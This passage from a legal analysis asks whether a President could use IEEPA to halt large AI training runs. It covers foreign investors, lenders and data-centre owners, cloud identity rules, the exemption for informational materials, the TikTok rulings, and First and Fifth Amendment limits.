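A President could look more moderate by applying the order only to developers with a foreign shareholder who owns more than, say, 10%. The order would then cover OpenAI and the example developer but miss Anthropic, SpaceX and probably others. IEEPA's text would not support the threshold, since the statutory phrase is "any interest".

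Easterbrook's approach in *Global Relief* is a more principled middle position because it depends on who controls the assets and who benefits from them. A foreign state that held most of a developer's votes, or took its models for its own use, would meet that test. A passive investor fits the test less well, because it benefits only if the company makes money and either pays some of it out or becomes more valuable. Anthropic recorded an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, so for now its foreign shareholders benefit mostly from a higher share price. This middle reading fits the cases best, and the known foreign shareholders of Anthropic and SpaceX would probably fall outside it. SoftBank's position is less certain because its 13% stake is much larger, though still far from control.

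### Foreign lenders

A lender can have a stronger legal claim to a developer's machines than a shareholder with far more money at stake.

Whether a foreign lender has an interest in an AI developer's chips depends on whether the loan is secured. An unsecured lender has a right to repayment, and IEEPA could be used to stop the developer from paying a foreign one. But the lender has no claim to any particular chip unless the developer defaults and the lender wins in court. In *Centrifugal Casting*, Iraq's possible claim against its supplier gave it no interest in the supplier's money, which suggests that an unsecured loan would not give a foreign lender an interest in the chips.

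Convertible notes are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, so they also give the lender a future interest in those shares. Amazon holds 14.7% of Anthropic, but would hold about 23.8% if it converted all its notes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. If a foreign company held similar notes, an order could prevent it from converting them. Its interest would still be in the debt and the future shares, and converting the notes would only make it another shareholder.

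SoftBank's own borrowing is less directly connected to the computers used for AI training. Under the terms of a $10 billion loan, SoftBank may have to provide more collateral or repay early if the value of OpenAI's preferred shares falls far enough. Observer notes that SoftBank has not pledged the shares themselves, so the lenders have no claim on them. A halt could badly hurt SoftBank and its lenders by lowering OpenAI's value, but that financial loss would not itself be a property interest in a data centre.

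A Japanese bank with a lien on the example developer's chips is in a different position, because its interest is in the chips themselves. Large loans usually come from a group of lenders who share the same collateral, so a foreign bank that supplied 2% of the money would have an interest in every pledged chip. SoftBank, by contrast, has about 13% of OpenAI but might have no interest in any chip that OpenAI owns. This is because section 1702 covers interests in property and does not mention influence. The result looks odd, since the bank has no say over what the developer trains.

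How much training the order could stop depends on which chips secure the loan. Suppose the example developer has 20,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, and has pledged half of them to the Japanese bank. With all 20,000, it would reach 10^26 operations in about 58 days. With only the unpledged half, it would need about 116 days and could still finish well within the six months.

Lenders are also easier to replace than shareholders. The developer could refinance with American lenders, or the foreign bank could sell its part of the loan to an American bank. The President could block those transactions too, but he would again be preserving the foreign interest in order to use it.

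An AI company may use chips that another company owns and has borrowed against. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an article in the financial newsletter capefearadvisors, describes a company that bought Google's chips, leases them to Anthropic and has about $35 billion of debt. Broadcom, an American chip company, guarantees $29 billion of that debt. The lenders' nationalities are not public. If some are foreign and have a lien on the chips, the government could have a good claim to control those chips, even though Anthropic owes these lenders nothing directly.

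### Foreign-owned data centres

OpenAI will soon rent data centres from a company with a foreign majority owner. SoftBank owns most of SB Energy, a California-based developer of power plants and data centres. On 17 August 2026, seventeen SB Energy subsidiaries signed 20-year leases with an OpenAI affiliate for about 8 gigawatts of planned computing capacity in southern Ohio. CNA's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* reports that SB Energy will build, own and operate the site. In January, SB Energy (2026) announced that it is also developing a 1.2-gigawatt data centre for OpenAI in Milam County, Texas.

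SB Energy clearly has an interest in its own buildings, but that interest may not be foreign. If the subsidiaries that signed the leases are American companies, SoftBank is again only a shareholder, and *Dole* supports OpenAI's argument that SoftBank does not own the campus. But SoftBank holds more than half of SB Energy, so under the logic of OFAC's 50 percent rule it would have an interest in all of SB Energy's property. Of the arrangements that developers have disclosed, this one gives the government its best argument that a foreign investor has an interest in a building meant for AI.

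The rule would no longer help if SoftBank's stake in SB Energy fell below 50%. That could happen because SB Energy has been preparing to sell shares to the public and Nvidia has agreed to invest $1.5 billion in it. OpenAI also holds rights to buy SB Energy shares, worth an estimated $5.5 billion according to Hindustan Times' *The $5.5 Billion Perk SoftBank’s Data-Center Venture Offered to Land OpenAI*. Those rights give an American company an interest in SB Energy and do not add to the foreign interest.

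An order could forbid training in SB Energy's buildings but could not, on this ground, cover chips that OpenAI or another American company installed there. OpenAI might move the chips, but it would need another building with enough electricity, and getting one at this scale could take longer than the halt. For now the order would stop very little training. The draft share-sale documents that Hindustan Times describes showed no SB Energy data centre in operation, and the Ohio campus should begin operating in phases from 2028.

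Once the campus is running, OpenAI would find this interest harder to remove than a foreign loan, which it could repay. To remove a foreign landlord, it would have to leave the site, buy it, or persuade SoftBank to give up its majority.

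## Foreign cloud customers, users and suppliers

Foreigners deal with American AI companies mostly as customers who rent computers and subscribe to models, or as suppliers of chips, data and software. In each case the foreigner is a party to a contract, which is among the easiest foreign interests to prove under IEEPA. It is less clear whether the President can use such a contract to stop training that the contract does not cover.

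### The cloud identity rules

The government has come closest to using IEEPA on AI training in its rules for cloud providers. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, directing the Commerce Department to make American providers verify their foreign customers' identities. The White House (2021) told Congress that the order relied on IEEPA and the 2015 cyber emergency. Trump was concerned about hackers who launch attacks from rented American servers and move to new servers before investigators can trace them.

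President Biden extended the idea to AI in Executive Order 14110. The White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) again cited the cyber emergency. Section 4.2(c) directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report foreigners who used their machines to train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Under Section 4.2(d), foreign companies that resell American computing power would have to verify their customers' identities. The Institute for Law & AI notes that these reports would also help enforce export controls, because a foreign company barred from buying advanced American chips can otherwise rent them.

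In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed one set of rules for both orders. A provider would collect each prospective customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment, and the internet addresses from which the customer used the account. If the customer or one of its "beneficial owners" was foreign, the provider would have to verify their identities before opening the account. It would keep the records until two years after the account closed or was last used.

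If the customer and all its beneficial owners were American, the rest of the rules would not apply. The example developer would probably qualify for the exemption. It counts as American because it is a Delaware corporation. Commerce defined a beneficial owner as an individual who owns at least 25% of the customer or exercises substantial control over it. The Gulf fund and the Japanese company are not individuals, and their stakes are well below 25%. Even a Canadian who ran the company from San Francisco would not be a foreign beneficial owner, because Commerce treated anyone located in the United States as a "United States person".

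Providers would have 15 days to report a transaction "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" that could result in the training of a covered model. The report would identify the customer and give the training run's estimated number of operations, expected start and finish dates and type of chip. It would also describe how the customer protected its model weights and list any unauthorised access to them in the past four years. Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions for a covered model separately and update them as the technology changed. It did not propose a threshold for the number of operations.

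The Bureau of Industry and Security gave four examples of training that providers would have to report:

- A foreign company rents an American provider's computers to train a model.
- An American company invests in a foreign one, partly by giving it computing credits that it is likely to use for training.
- An American company agrees to train a small model for a foreign customer, but the model turns out to be more capable than planned.
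- An American company trains a model for a foreign customer on computers housed in another company's building.

In the last two examples, Americans do the training themselves. Commerce evidently thought IEEPA could cover work by American engineers on machines in the United States if a foreigner had ordered the model. But Commerce was asking only for a report, and the training could continue once the provider had filed one.

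### When a provider would have to refuse service

Under the proposal, each provider would write its own procedures for customers it could not identify, including when to refuse, restrict or close an account. A provider would also have to stop supplying a foreign reseller that persistently failed to report training by its customers.

The Secretary of Commerce could go further and forbid providers from serving particular foreigners who repeatedly used American cloud services for cyberattacks. He could also forbid or restrict accounts for foreigners in a country where a significant number of people did so. He would first have to consult other departments and consider the harm to legitimate business and to American providers' ability to compete. A ban would expire after 365 days unless he extended it.

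These bans would be slow to take effect. The proposed regulation gave providers 180 days to comply, although Commerce's explanation of it mentioned 30 days. With a 180-day delay, a ban would start about when the example order ended.

The rules have apparently never taken effect. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, lists Commerce as processing public comments from 29 April 2024, when the comment period closed, and shows no later step. The entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), also lists the rules as proposed, but it relies on a copy from March 2025.

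President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the training reports, on 20 January 2025. His own 2021 order is still in effect, and the Federal Register (2026) notice that continued the cyber emergency in March lists that order among the steps taken to address the emergency. Commerce could therefore still adopt the identity checks, but a President who wanted training reports under IEEPA would probably have to sign a new order.

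### Suppliers linked to foreign adversaries

Another IEEPA programme covers technology that Americans buy from foreigners. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs it under Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in May 2019 to protect American information and communications systems from foreign adversaries. The order lets the department prohibit Americans from buying, installing or using such technology if the transaction involves property in which a foreigner has an interest, including "an interest in a contract for the provision of the technology or service".

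Those words help the government when a foreign supplier owns nothing in the United States except its contract rights. They are the President's reading of IEEPA, so a court would not have to accept them. But they are hard to dispute, since a party to a contract plainly has an interest in it.

In June 2024, Commerce completed its first action against a named company under this programme, prohibiting Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, from providing its products in the United States or to Americans elsewhere. Kaspersky had to stop new sales on 20 July and updates on 29 September. Americans could keep using the software without penalty, though it would soon have been of little use without updates. They could also switch to another company's program and use their computers as before.

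An AI developer that managed its data centre with Chinese software could lose that software in the same way, and its training might stop until it found a replacement. But Executive Order 13873 covers only suppliers linked to a short list of foreign adversaries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A President could sign a broader order that also covered Japanese or German suppliers, because IEEPA does not require the foreigner to be hostile. The foreign interest would still be in the supplier's product and contract.

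### Outbound investment and training thresholds

The outbound investment rules are more like the example order because they restrict Americans and use training-compute thresholds. In August 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14105, which declared a new emergency over China's progress in sensitive technologies. The Treasury's rules took effect on 2 January 2025. They bar Americans from making certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the systems are trained mainly on biological sequence data. Americans must notify the Treasury about investments involving systems above 10^23.

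The general prohibition therefore starts at a tenth of the example order's limit. These rules are good evidence that a President can use IEEPA to restrict what Americans do and can base the restriction on the size of a training run. But in each case an American is acquiring an interest in a foreign company or entering a venture with one. The Treasury uses the number of operations to decide which foreign companies are dangerous, and it does not claim power over an American company that passes the same threshold at home.

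Congress has since given outbound investment controls their own statute, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which is part of the December 2025 defence authorisation law. It adds the controls to the Defense Production Act and extends them beyond China to countries such as Russia and Iran. The Treasury has 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations, and the existing rules continue in the meantime. A developer could argue that Congress considered the dangers of advanced AI and chose to restrict investment abroad rather than training at home. This offers only modest support for the developer's case, because Congress may not have considered a domestic halt.

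### Which transactions IEEPA reaches

The table covers only the foreign-interest requirement. "Reached" means the government would probably succeed on that point, and "arguable" means a court could reasonably decide either way. Even where a transaction is reached, the President would still need a foreign threat and a measure that deals with it.

| Transaction | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign company trains in an American data centre | Reached | It is a party to the rental contract and has a right to use the machines |
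| An American developer trains a model that a foreign company has ordered | Reached for that model | The foreign company has contractual rights to the result |
| An American developer rents from an American provider that also serves foreigners | Not reached | The foreign customers have no claim to the developer's machines |
| A developer trains in its own data centre | Not reached in itself | The government must find a foreign claim to something the run uses |
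| A developer sells model access abroad | Reached for the sales, arguable for training | Foreign customers have rights to the service but not usually to the model behind it |
| A developer uses imported chips it has paid for | Not reached | The seller has normally kept no claim to them |
| A developer uses foreign-owned data or software under licence | Reached for the data or software, arguable for the trained model | The owner keeps its copyright and its rights under the licence |

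The government's power applies to the foreign party's contract or property and does not extend to the developer's other work. Suppose a French company and the example developer rent separate halls of a data centre in Virginia. An order based on the French company's contract could end that company's training run, but the developer could continue training in its own hall. The provider might then rent the developer the machines that the French company had to give up.

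A foreign customer that lost access could also try to train elsewhere. When Commerce asked for comments on the cloud rules in 2021, some respondents warned that foreign customers would move to foreign providers. If the government feared the French company might lose control of its model, a ban on using American computers might only move the danger abroad.

Cloud providers often divide one physical computer among several customers, so a foreign customer might have a right to use part of a machine that the developer is also using. The government could then claim a foreign interest in the whole machine. That claim would be easy to defeat, because the provider could move the foreign customer to another computer, and large training runs usually don't share machines with other customers' work.

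The developer may also be using machines today that a foreign customer has reserved for next month. OFAC's definition includes future interests, so the government could stop the provider from giving the foreign customer the machines. Stopping the developer from using them now would be much harder to justify, because the developer's right to use them comes from its own contract with an American provider.

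### Imported chips

A foreign manufacturer that has sold its chips and received full payment normally has no right to decide how the buyer uses them. It may still own patents on their design, and OFAC lists patents as property. But the Supreme Court held in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017) that a patent owner's patent rights in a product end when it sells the product, even if it sells it abroad. The manufacturer could not use its patents to stop a training run on those chips, so it is hard to see how the patents could count as a foreign interest that lets the President stop one.

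A warranty makes little difference to this. If the manufacturer has promised to repair faulty chips, it has an interest in the service contract, and an order could forbid it to make the repairs. The example developer would lose some computing power as chips failed, but it could keep using the rest.

The government would have a much better claim if the manufacturer had kept title until the buyer finished paying. It could also block chips that a foreign seller had not yet delivered, because IEEPA expressly covers imports of property in which a foreigner has an interest. Blocking new chips could seriously hinder the developer's plans for the following year, but it would do little to affect a training run on machines the developer bought last year.

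The software that operates the example developer's chips may leave it vulnerable to an order. Manufacturers usually license this software and still own it after selling the chips. If the manufacturer of the developer's chips also wrote their operating software, an order could forbid the developer to use it, and the chips would be useless for training without substitute software. The manufacturer's ownership of the software would satisfy the foreign-interest requirement even if the developer owned the data centre outright.

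The government could not use this argument against most American developers. They mainly use chips manufactured by a Taiwanese company but designed by American companies such as Nvidia and Google, which also supply the software. A President who relied on foreign chip software would therefore stop only developers who had chosen a foreign system.

### Foreign data and software under licence

A French newspaper that licenses its archive to the example developer has a clearer interest in the training data than the novelist whose book the developer copied without permission. The newspaper's contract may entitle it to payments, or to have its articles deleted when the contract ends. An order could stop the developer from using the archive, unless IEEPA's exemption for informational materials protected that use.

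The developer could remove the archive and train on its other data. If it had already finished training, the government would have to argue that the newspaper had an interest in the model as well. That argument would be weak if the newspaper had granted an ordinary licence for a fixed fee, and stronger if the licence gave it a share of the model's revenue or let it demand that the developer withdraw the model.

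Licensed software can be harder to replace than data. If a German company supplies the program that assigns work to the developer's 20,000 chips, the developer might need weeks to install another. But after an order aimed at that program, the developer could train again once it had installed the replacement, and the order wouldn't affect other developers that used American programs.

Open-source software could let the government cover nearly every developer at once. Linux, the operating system in most large data centres, contains code by thousands of programmers in many countries. Many of them, or their employers, still own the copyright in their code, though anyone may use it for free. A President could prohibit anyone from running Linux for training above 10^26 operations, and the order would concern the use of property in which foreign nationals literally have an interest.

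Unlike the arguments from foreign shareholders or lenders, this one would work against a developer with no foreign business. Replacing Linux would probably take longer than the six-month halt. But the argument would also apply to hospitals, banks and nearly everyone else who uses a computer, so a court would probably look for a foreign interest more closely connected to the activity the President wanted to stop.

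### Training paid for by foreign customers

The government could object that it is artificial to separate the developer's training from its foreign sales. The example developer earns 30% of its revenue from foreign customers, some of that revenue pays for training, and those customers will use the next model. In *Global Relief*, Judge Easterbrook asked who would benefit from an American organisation's property. Foreigners would benefit from this model, which the developer is training partly to sell to them.

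The government could also cite the cloud proposal, in which Commerce included training done "for" a foreign person even when an American company did the training. If a developer trains a model to sell in Japan and Germany, a government lawyer could argue that it is training the model for Japanese and German customers.

The argument from funding is the weaker part of this objection. Once a customer has paid for service already received, the money belongs to the developer. The customer cannot decide how the developer spends it and has no interest in the chips the developer buys, just as a diner has no interest in a restaurant's new oven. Global Relief was different because it collected money to spend on people abroad.

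Foreign customers' future use of the next model is a better argument, but most of them have no right to that model. They subscribe to a service that the developer can change and that either side can usually end. They also benefit only if they pay, whereas the people Global Relief helped received charity. If an expected sale were enough, an American aircraft factory would be subject to IEEPA whenever a foreign airline was likely to buy its next aeroplane.

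Commerce's examples do not go that far either, since each involves an identified foreign company and a particular arrangement for training. The exemption for American customers also suggests a narrower view. If an American developer rented computers in its own name, trained a model and sold access to it worldwide, its provider would apparently not have to report the training under the proposed rules.

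An advance order from a foreign customer would strengthen the government's case. Suppose a Gulf government paid the example developer $1 billion for a model trained on Arabic texts, to run in that government's data centre. Like Iraq with the furnaces in *Consarc*, the buyer would have an interest in the product it had ordered, so the President could stop the developer from training or delivering that model.

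If the developer planned to adapt a general model for the Gulf government, the general model would be a closer case, because the developer would need it to fulfil the order but would also sell it to other customers. A court could hold that the Gulf government had an interest only in the Arabic version, and the developer could argue that it would have trained the general model anyway. The developer's position would be weaker if the $1 billion had paid for most of the work or if the contract required it to begin training the general model by a certain date.

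If foreign governments ordered models in advance, contracts like this might support stopping some of the largest runs, but they would not support a halt for every developer. A developer could also avoid a halt on this basis by refusing such orders, or by returning the money before the President blocked the refund.

### What a ban on foreign sales would do

The alternative is the indirect order, a ban on foreign sales by any developer that trains above 10^26 operations.

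Suppose the example developer has annual revenue of $40 billion. Its foreign customers would then pay $12 billion a year, or $6 billion over six months. If serving them costs 40% of that, losing them for six months would save $2.4 billion in costs and leave the developer $3.6 billion worse off, which is 18 times the cost of a training run that uses $200 million of computing time.

But the developer would compare the $3.6 billion with the cost of delaying its next model. If the new model would raise annual revenue by a quarter, or $10 billion, a six-month delay would cost $5 billion in revenue, or about $3 billion after serving costs. On these figures, stopping would cost slightly less than training. The developer might still continue if it feared that a rival would take its American customers.

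A ban would be less effective if it applied whether or not the developer was training, because the developer would lose its foreign revenue either way and gain nothing by stopping. The ban would also free chips that the developer could use for training. If the developer used 10,000 of its 20,000 chips for training and the rest to serve customers, and foreigners accounted for 30% of customer use, the ban would free 3,000 chips. Moving them to the training run would cut the time needed to reach 10^26 operations from 116 days to about 89. The actual gain might be smaller, because chips that serve customers may be in a different building or poorly suited to training.

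In June 2026 the government used its export-control powers, not IEEPA, to cut off foreign users of a major American model. On 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not give access only to Americans with its existing controls, so it disabled the affected models for everyone. Commerce allowed a limited group of vetted users to return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on 30 June. In the meantime, Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over its loss of access.

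The example developer might therefore lose much more than 30% of its revenue under a sudden ban. If it had to withdraw all its models for 18 days because it could not identify foreign users, it would lose nearly $2 billion, compared with about $600 million if it could exclude only foreigners. It would have a strong reason to collect its users' nationalities in advance, and HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to allow this.

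Restrictions on foreign employees might disrupt training more directly than lost sales, and the employees' expertise could be harder to replace than a customer's payments. Many of the engineers working on a run might no longer be allowed to see the model. American engineers could continue, but a developer that depended heavily on foreign staff might have to pause the run while it reorganised the work.

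A conditional sales ban would still only pressure the developer to halt training, without prohibiting it. The developer could lawfully finish the run and sell the model to American customers. If the ban lasted only six months, the developer could then offer the new model to its former foreign customers.

A President could increase the pressure by barring any developer that trained above the limit from selling abroad for several years. That would cost the example developer $12 billion in revenue each year at current sales. But tying the ban to training would also help the developer in court. If the threat was that foreigners would misuse American models, the President could stop foreign sales whether or not the developer trained another model. Lifting the ban only for developers that stopped training would be evidence that he was using foreign sales to obtain a domestic halt.

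The pressure would be weakest on a developer that sold only to Americans or had no sales yet. A new company with enough money from American investors could train above the limit throughout the ban without losing any revenue.

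## The exemption for information and the constitutional protections of American companies

Even if a court accepts that the threat is sufficiently foreign and that a foreigner has an interest in the property the training run uses, the order could still fail. Section 1702(b) excludes the import and export of information from the President's IEEPA powers, and the Constitution gives American companies protections that no statute can remove.

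### What Congress exempted

Section 1702(b) bars the President from using IEEPA to "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" certain exempt subjects. The two exemptions that matter for AI cover personal communications that transfer nothing of value, which Congress exempted in 1977, and the import or export of "any information or informational materials".

The Berman Amendment of 1988 added an exemption for informational materials. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Opinion* (2020) recounts that the government had seized magazines and books from countries under embargo, and that the Treasury had restricted how Americans could pay for such materials from Cuba. The 1988 version listed publications, films, posters, photographs, tapes and similar items. In 1994 Congress added CD-ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds, inserted the broader word "information", and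 extended the exemption to every "format or medium of transmission". The conference report on the 1994 change stated that no embargo should restrict trade in information protected by the First Amendment.

The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* excludes from the exemption for information exports that the espionage laws forbid and exports that the government controls under two sections of the Export Administration Act of 1979. Congress repealed both sections in 2018 but left the references to them in IEEPA. The government would argue that the second exclusion now covers exports controlled under the replacement statute, while a developer would argue that it no longer covers any exports.

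That dispute has limited practical importance. If the government already controls the export of a model, it can enforce that control without IEEPA, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. The exception also applies only to exports, so it would not help a President who wanted to restrict imports of training data.

### The TikTok rulings

Two judges considered the word "indirectly" in 2020. President Trump had used the supply-chain emergency against TikTok, a video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, with more than 100 million American users. He said the Chinese Communist Party might use the app to collect Americans' data and spread propaganda.

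The Commerce Department then banned companies from distributing or updating the app through app stores, hosting it, speeding up the delivery of its content, carrying its internet traffic under direct contracts, or using its code in other software. The app store ban was due to start on 27 September 2020 and the other four on 12 November. Commerce did not forbid anyone to post or watch a video, and it said the bans applied only to dealings between businesses.

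In *Marland v. Trump*, three people who earned money from TikTok videos sued in Pennsylvania. One of them, Cosette Rinab, made between $5,000 and $10,000 per brand video. On 30 October Judge Wendy Beetlestone suspended the bans because they would stop Americans from exchanging videos on the app with each other and with more than 600 million users abroad. She accepted that a rule with only a "tangential" effect on information might be lawful, but these bans would have closed the app to Americans.

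TikTok brought its own case, *TikTok v. Trump*, in Washington. Judge Carl Nichols suspended the app-store ban on the day it was due to start and the other bans on 7 December. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2020), he considered the government's purpose as well as the rule's effect. He reasoned that a rule regulates information indirectly if the government is using it to control information in a roundabout way. If the government has another goal and the rule restricts information only as a side effect, the burden is incidental and IEEPA allows it.

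Nichols found from the government's own documents that officials wanted to keep users' data from reaching China and propaganda from reaching Americans. Commerce had defined the data to include text, images, video and audio, so its goal was to control information. Nichols compared this with closing the New York Times. The government might be able to do that if the newspaper were smuggling drugs, but it could not use IEEPA to cut off the newspaper's ink to stop it from publishing news.

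Nichols also found that the bans probably violated the exemption for personal communications. The government had argued that users' messages did not qualify because they were valuable to TikTok. He replied that telephone calls are valuable to telephone companies too. In his view, a communication loses the exemption only if the people communicating transfer something of value to each other.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia also faulted Commerce under the Administrative Procedure Act for ignoring an obvious alternative. Commerce's bans would have taken effect on 12 November even if ByteDance had already sold TikTok's American business, although Commerce had recognised that a complete sale could remove the danger. A developer could make a similar argument if OFAC halted training to prevent theft without considering stricter security.

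The U.S. Department of Commerce complied with Beetlestone's order while the government appealed both rulings. On appeal in the Washington case, the government argued that its concern was data such as users' locations and browsing histories, and that they could post the same videos elsewhere, according to Jeydel and Egan (2021), in *An "IEEPA-Free Zone" for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?*

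The Biden administration asked the courts to pause the appeals in February 2021, and Biden revoked Trump's order that June (Ellison 2021, *Trust the Process?*). The appeals courts had not decided whether purpose or effect was the right test, so a judge hearing a challenge to an AI order could use either.

### Whether a halt regulates information

The exemption covers importing and exporting, but a training run can take place without either. If the example developer trains in its own data centre on data it already holds, and keeps the finished model there, no information crosses a border. The developer would have to argue that the halt *indirectly* restricts something else, such as its later sales abroad or its collection of foreign data.

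**Model outputs.** The text and images that a model produces for foreign customers are the easiest to classify as informational materials. The exemption covers commercial exports, so it applies even if the developer charges for them. This is a serious problem for the indirect order, which would ban foreign sales by developers that train above the limit. The government could say it was banning a service, but both TikTok judges did not treat a similar description of the bans before them as decisive.

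A halt on training has a weaker connection to outputs. Under Beetlestone's approach, the developer could show that its next model would have written millions of answers for people abroad. But its existing models could keep answering those people during the halt, whereas the TikTok bans would have stopped Americans from using the app. A judge could reasonably call a six-month delay in better answers tangential.

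Under Nichols's approach, the result depends on the threat the President has declared. If he wants to prevent a system from escaping human control, his target is the system's behaviour, and the effect on exports is incidental. If he is worried that the next model will write persuasive propaganda or explain how to make weapons, he is trying to control the content it produces. A developer could then argue that the halt is an indirect way to restrict information.

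Foreign theft is harder to classify. A President who wants to keep foreign spies from stealing models is trying to stop the models from leaving the country, much as Commerce tried to stop users' data from reaching China. An order based on theft could therefore be more vulnerable under section 1702(b).

The government would have two good replies. First, Congress wanted to protect trade in ideas, and a spy who copies a company's model is not trading with the company. Second, a 2014 provision lets the President use IEEPA against economic espionage in cyberspace. Nichols accepted that curbing such espionage was a legitimate goal, but held that it did not create an exception for measures that also target information.

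The government would argue that model weights are not information under the exemption. They are numbers that control what a computer does, and the Institute for Law & AI describes them as purely functional because people cannot read or interpret them. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) makes a similar argument, comparing weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. In *Bernstein*, a 1999 case about an encryption program, a federal appeals court declined to treat object code as protected speech, although the decision is not binding. Because the 1994 conference report links the exemption to the First Amendment, a judge who thought weights were not speech might also hold that they were not exempt.

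The developer could answer that Congress wrote "any information", which is broader than "any speech". The statute lists CD-ROMs, which nobody can read without a machine. Weights also store patterns learned from text, which the model uses to produce more text. Mark and Scher acknowledge the argument that a language model's function is itself expressive, which would make it hard for a court to separate function from expression.

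The statute's wording favors the developer's argument, but its purpose favors the government's. Whether weights are exempt may not matter for a company that keeps its weights secret and in the United States, because it is not exporting them. It matters more for a developer that plans to publish its weights for download worldwide. If weights are exempt, that developer could argue that a halt blocks their export by preventing their creation.

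The Treasury has tried to limit the exemption in a way that would defeat this argument. Its regulations allow the President to restrict dealings in informational materials that are "not fully created and in existence" at the time, which would describe a model in training. Nichols refused to apply the rule as broadly as it was written, because the government could then control information by restricting the services that help to create it. Another judge might accept the rule, but under *Loper Bright* would have to decide independently whether it matched the statute.

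IEEPA exempts imports of informational materials, which plainly include the books, articles and photographs used as training data. The government could argue that a training halt would still let a developer import and read a French newspaper's archive. If the President's concern is the finished model, the effect on imports is probably incidental.

The exemption creates a much bigger problem if the government relies on the training data as the property in which foreigners have an interest. An order against training on foreign works would expressly restrict the use of foreign information and remove much of the reason to import it, an effect that would be hard to call incidental. An order based on a Japanese bank's lien on chips would avoid this problem.

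### Whether the First Amendment protects training

A developer would also challenge the halt directly under the First Amendment, which would not require it to show an import or export. It could argue that the government was preventing it from building a tool that people use to speak and learn.

Mark and Scher, who favour government approval for advanced models, think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Engineers write the algorithms in languages such as Python, discuss them and teach them to students. The example order would allow all of this. It would forbid only running the algorithms above a certain scale, and a court could treat that as regulating conduct rather than speech.

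The two authors also think the First Amendment probably protects a model's outputs as the speech of its users. Readers and listeners have rights too, which is why the Supreme Court has protected Americans' access to foreign propaganda. A developer's American customers might therefore sue, as the creators did in *Marland*. Their case would be difficult because the model they had been denied would not yet exist, and existing models would remain available.

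If a court decided that a halt restricted speech, it would next ask whether the government had chosen its target because of the content of the speech. A limit of 10^26 operations applies equally to a model trained on poetry and one trained on computer code. Courts usually allow such a rule if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. A halt justified by a credible danger of losing control of a model could meet that test. A halt limited to models with particular political opinions would face a far stricter test.

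A ban on publishing AI research would also be harder to defend. In the Mark and Scher analysis, it would be a classic prior restraint, meaning the government stops speech before it occurs. Courts presume such restraints unconstitutional, so the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The President could reduce the legal risk by letting researchers publish their methods during the halt.

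Cases about the International Criminal Court show how an IEEPA order can restrict speech without mentioning it. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on foreigners who help the court pursue Americans or citizens of allied countries. Americans could face penalties for providing services to anyone sanctioned. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine barred the government from enforcing the order against two human-rights advocates who wanted to work with the court's prosecutor.

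The next year, a judge in Washington considered sanctions on Francesca Albanese, an Italian legal scholar and United Nations expert who had urged the court to prosecute Israelis and American executives. Her husband and her American daughter sued. On 13 May 2026 the judge suspended the order as it applied to Albanese. He called the order a content-based restriction because it covered speech only if that speech "has the function or purpose of benefitting" a sanctioned person, a phrase he quoted from a 2021 ruling. The ACLU's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026) reproduces the opinion and records that the government appealed two days later.

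These rulings do not help much against a halt that leaves people free to speak, but they would help more if OFAC designated a developer and banned everyone from providing it with services. An American safety researcher who wrote a report for the company, or advised it on how to respond to the government, might then break the law because the company benefited from the work. The government could offer licences for some of this work, but the judge in the Albanese case held that having to depend on a licence could itself injure a person's constitutional rights.

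### Freezing an American company's property

A designation or an investigative freeze would give the developer stronger constitutional arguments than a halt on training alone. The Fifth Amendment requires due process before the government takes a person's property, which usually means notice, reasons and a chance to respond. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable seizures and usually requires a judge to approve a seizure in advance. A foreign organisation with no presence or property in the United States may have neither protection.

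*KindHearts v. Geithner* (2009) concerned an Ohio charity that the government suspected of supporting Hamas. OFAC froze the charity's assets while deciding whether to designate it. According to Ellison, the freeze shut the charity down indefinitely and threatened its existence as a corporation. The federal trial court held that the freeze was a seizure because the government had seriously interfered with an American corporation's possession of its property. It also found that OFAC had not given the charity adequate notice of the reasons.

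The court ruled for KindHearts without a trial, but the charity did not immediately get its money back. In a second ruling in 2010, the judge gave the government a chance to show that it had probable cause when it imposed the freeze. A developer might similarly prove that an investigative freeze was unconstitutional and still be unable to use its machines while the government tried to justify it.

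The federal appeals court for the western states issued a mixed ruling in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012). OFAC had frozen the Oregon charity's property over its alleged support for al-Qaida, then designated it. The court found that OFAC had violated due process because the freeze kept the charity from spending any of its money, the risk of a mistake was high, and OFAC had not shown that withholding its reasons protected national security.

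The charity still lost on that point because, as WilmerHale explains, the court considered the violation harmless, meaning it did not affect the outcome. An AI developer might have a better chance of showing that proper notice would have mattered. With notice, the company could have shown that it had repaid the loan behind a foreign bank's lien that OFAC relied on, or had its engineers explain a safety test that OFAC misread.

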